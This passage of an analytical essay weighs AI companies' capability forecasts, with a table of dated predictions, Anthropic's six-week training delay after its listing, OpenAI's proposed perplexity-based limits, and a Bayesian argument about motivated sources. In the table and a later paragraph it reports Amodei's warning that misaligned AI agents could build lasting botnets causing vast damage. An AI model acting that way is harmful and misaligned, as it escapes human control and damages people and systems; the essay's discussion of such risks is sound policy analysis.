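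Executives' statements to their staff are mostly private. Albergotti, a technology journalist, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it", and even a critic he cites agreed that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried. Contracts may be better evidence of what executives believe. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* reports that Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing and must pay much of it even if demand disappoints. A company that privately expected AI to stall would be unlikely to sign such contracts, though they could pay off without AGI.

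### How dated forecasts turned out

| Forecast | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Missed for code in general; disputed for Anthropic |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Missed |
| Anthropic, March 2025: powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Not yet here; a few months remain |
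| OpenAI, May 2023: AI could exceed experts in most fields | By May 2033 | Open |
| Huang, March 2024: AI does well on any human test | About March 2029 | Open |
| Amodei, September 2026: misaligned agents could build lasting botnets | March to September 2027 | Open |

Amodei made the two forecasts about code at the Council on Foreign Relations. In October 2025 he said that the first had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, put Claude's share of the company's merged code at over 80 percent in May, eight months after that forecast's deadline. The figures could be compatible, since engineers may discard much of what a model writes before merging the rest. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* claims only that AI writes "most of the code at major AI companies".

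Amodei's forecast was therefore too early, even for the company where it was most likely to come true. But it was much closer to correct than it sounded at the time, because Claude's share had been in the low single digits before February 2025. People who dismissed the forecast as marketing and expected little change were further off.

If the share was still below 90 percent in May 2026, the six months Amodei predicted had become at least fourteen. Stretching Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by the same factor would move it from March 2027 to late 2029. A forecast about code is a poor basis for correcting one about Nobel-level AI, but officials would still do better to adjust a biased source's forecast this way than to believe or ignore it. At Evian in June 2026, Amodei gave a later date himself, predicting AI better than humans at everything in one to two years, though that is a higher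 bar than Nobel-level AI.

The last forecast in the table comes from his September essay. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that such botnets could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Like his 2023 warning about biological weapons, this forecast is about what could happen, so a year without such damage wouldn't refute it.

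### The essays of November 30, 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. Eleven days later, Amodei published a second essay on the pace of frontier AI development and announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. He said no incident had prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He asked Congress to let the government block the training or use of models that become much more capable without matching safeguards. He also wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones.

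Hours later Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They want companies to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They propose measuring capability partly by perplexity, which is low when a model predicts text well. For *N* words (or parts of words) to which the model gave probabilities *p₁* to *p_N*, it is

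exp(−(ln *p₁* + … + ln *p_N*) / *N*)

A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

Amodei's six-week delay has a real drawback, though perhaps a modest one. He put the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so six weeks is between 12 and 23 percent of it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues during the delay and that Anthropic is moving more than 100 further employees to security and safety work. Earlier, in a sample week in July, only about 6 percent of the computing power for Anthropic's AI research had gone to safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

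The shares rose 15.9 percent that day, but this is only weak evidence that investors didn't mind the essay, because the shares had fallen the week before and index funds had to buy the stock that afternoon.

### Sincere and strategic readings

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the best case that Amodei's essay was strategic. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. It had released new models ten days before the listing, so delaying the training didn't affect what it was selling. Having just raised $81 billion, Anthropic can also afford mandatory testing more easily than a company still trying to reach the frontier. Democrats had won the midterm elections, which made new rules more likely, so Anthropic had reason to help design them.

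According to the same post, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its prospectus on October 26, before it sold any shares to the public. This strongly supports the sincere reading. Amodei didn't wait until Anthropic had raised the money to reveal the delay, and the delay is probably real, because a false statement in the prospectus would have carried legal risk.

The post also argues that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 repeatedly came out around the time of a launch or a financing event. This argument is weaker than it seems, because a warning published in a random month would probably have been close to such an event too. Going by the post and by CNA's *Anthropic's path from AI startup to industry-defining IPO* (2026), Anthropic raised money, took a step toward its listing or released a major model in at least seven of the year's first eleven months.

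Some of Amodei's requests run against Anthropic's interest. METR had estimated that AI accounted for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, so a 60-to-90-day wait would probably hurt it more than a rival that relies less on its own models. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also wrote that obeying AI safety laws should not protect companies from lawsuits. His support for export controls does not run against Anthropic's interest, because they mainly hurt Nvidia and Anthropic's Chinese rivals.

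OpenAI's essay can be read as strategic, partly because Altman and Brockman set no threshold and named nobody to enforce one. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that they want standards shared among companies and give governments no specific role. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's perplexity figures because the company calculates them with internal code, and its chief scientist admits that the measure is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Brockman's donations to Leading the Future also seem inconsistent with a call for limits.

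OpenAI's actions support the view that Altman is sincere. It had paused training its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", held back a finished model, and put off its share sale. Altman wrote that limits were "not a natural position for me to be excited about" (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). He had also argued for regulating superhuman AI in February 2015, before OpenAI existed. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* (2023) takes this as a sign of sincerity, since he had nothing at stake then. The pause is better evidence than the essay, which commits OpenAI to little beyond publishing its perplexity figures.

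Both companies probably believe that their next models could be dangerous, and both would like rules that suit them. Neither essay helps much with a timeline. OpenAI's contains no date, and Amodei wrote that AI can't yet build its own successor but may be able to "in the near future". A company could accept a six-week delay because it fears the model it is about to train, regardless of when it expects AGI.

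### Why a motive doesn't refute a forecast

Suppose an official thinks there is a 30 percent chance of AGI within five years. Suppose also that a company that needs capital would predict this 95 percent of the time if AGI is that close, and 60 percent of the time if it isn't. Hearing the company's prediction should raise her estimate from 30 percent to about 40 percent. If a disinterested expert would make the same prediction 80 percent of the time if AGI is that close, and 20 percent of the time if it isn't, hearing it from the expert instead should raise her estimate from 30 percent to about 63 percent.

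If a company would predict AGI soon no matter what, its forecast isn't evidence either way, and an official who put the chance at 30 percent before hearing it should stay at 30 percent. An official who discovers that a source has a motive should go back to what she would have believed without that source. Critics of the industry sometimes go further and treat the motive as evidence that AGI is far away.

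Developers may also have believed in short timelines before they had a motive to promote them. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to found an AI company, join one or invest in one. Amodei told Big Technology for *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) that he was among the most bullish about how fast AI would improve, and that as AI got more powerful, "I've wanted to say those things more forcefully, more publicly". He was choosing his emphasis for effect, not inventing a date. A sincere forecast can still be wrong, and a company whose staff joined because they expected AGI soon has few people inside it who will argue for a later date such as 2045.

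A forecast that goes against the speaker's interest deserves extra weight. If Anthropic had announced in October 2026 that AGI was twenty years away, officials should have taken the forecast very seriously, because the company was about to ask investors for $81 billion.
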